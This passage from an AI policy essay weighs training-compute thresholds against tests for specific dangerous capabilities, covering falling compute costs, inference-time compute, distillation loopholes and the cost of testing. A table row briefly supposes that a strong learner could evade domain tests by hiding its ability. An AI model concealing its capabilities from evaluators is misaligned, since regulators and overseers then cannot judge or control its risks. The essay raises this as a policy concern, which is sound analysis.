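The best objection is that training compute is a changing and incomplete measure of danger. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate and 3 × 10²² at the fast one. The lower figure is below even the European Commission's indicative level for a general-purpose model. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and would catch more harmless models each time.

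Companies can also shift computing power from training models to using them. According to Goemans and colleagues, a model with four billion parameters matched some larger reasoning models when a new technique let it compute for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the existing compute regimes it compared impose no duties on such use. Cloud companies could watch for unusual activity, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

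Accounting rules also matter. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear rules leave loopholes. Distillation is one if the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. But a rule that counts everything may discourage safety work that uses compute, and they want accounting standards to avoid that.

### Regulating specific dangerous abilities

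*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that policy should depend on particular high-stakes abilities, such as fully autonomous AI research, rather than on whether a system has crossed a vague line called AGI. A system that cannot fold clothes might still threaten national security.

This approach applies to A's chemistry specialist regardless of what the rest of the product can do, and it doesn't burden a broad but weak assistant. Makers can't avoid it by splitting a product if one of the parts still has the dangerous ability. A test of autonomous AI research might also catch C's builder before it produced anything harmful.

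Tests for dangerous capabilities require experts in each danger, and some require secret material. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers cannot easily measure what a model would do with classified data or restricted equipment. Publishing the test questions could also help the people the rule is meant to stop.

The main objection to a list of dangerous abilities is that it includes only dangers somebody has foreseen. A strong learner might pass every safety test and then acquire a listed ability three months later. A network of agents might have an ability that none of its members has. Such a list would also do little about job losses, which can result from many ordinary skills.

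The two kinds of avoidance test these remedies in different ways:

| Remedy | Does it catch a split product? | Does it catch a strong learner with a low count? |
|---|---|---|
| Count whole systems | Yes, if the regulator can identify the parts | No |
| Test on new domains | B's halves, but not A's | Yes, unless it hides its ability |
| Compute threshold | Yes, if the parts share a large model | Yes, if its training was large |
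| Tests of dangerous abilities | Yes, if one part has the ability | Only once it has the ability |

A regulator could limit the cost of testing by using a cheap measure to choose which products take the expensive tests. *Beyond Training* recommends training compute as a first screen for this reason, though not as a complete system of rules. Suppose 1,000 products are on the market and a full set of tests costs $1 million per product. Testing all of them would cost $1 billion, but if only 40 exceed the compute threshold, testing those would cost $40 million. A's small specialists would fall below that threshold, so the regulator would still need to count the domains the whole product covers to find the risks that come from its breadth.
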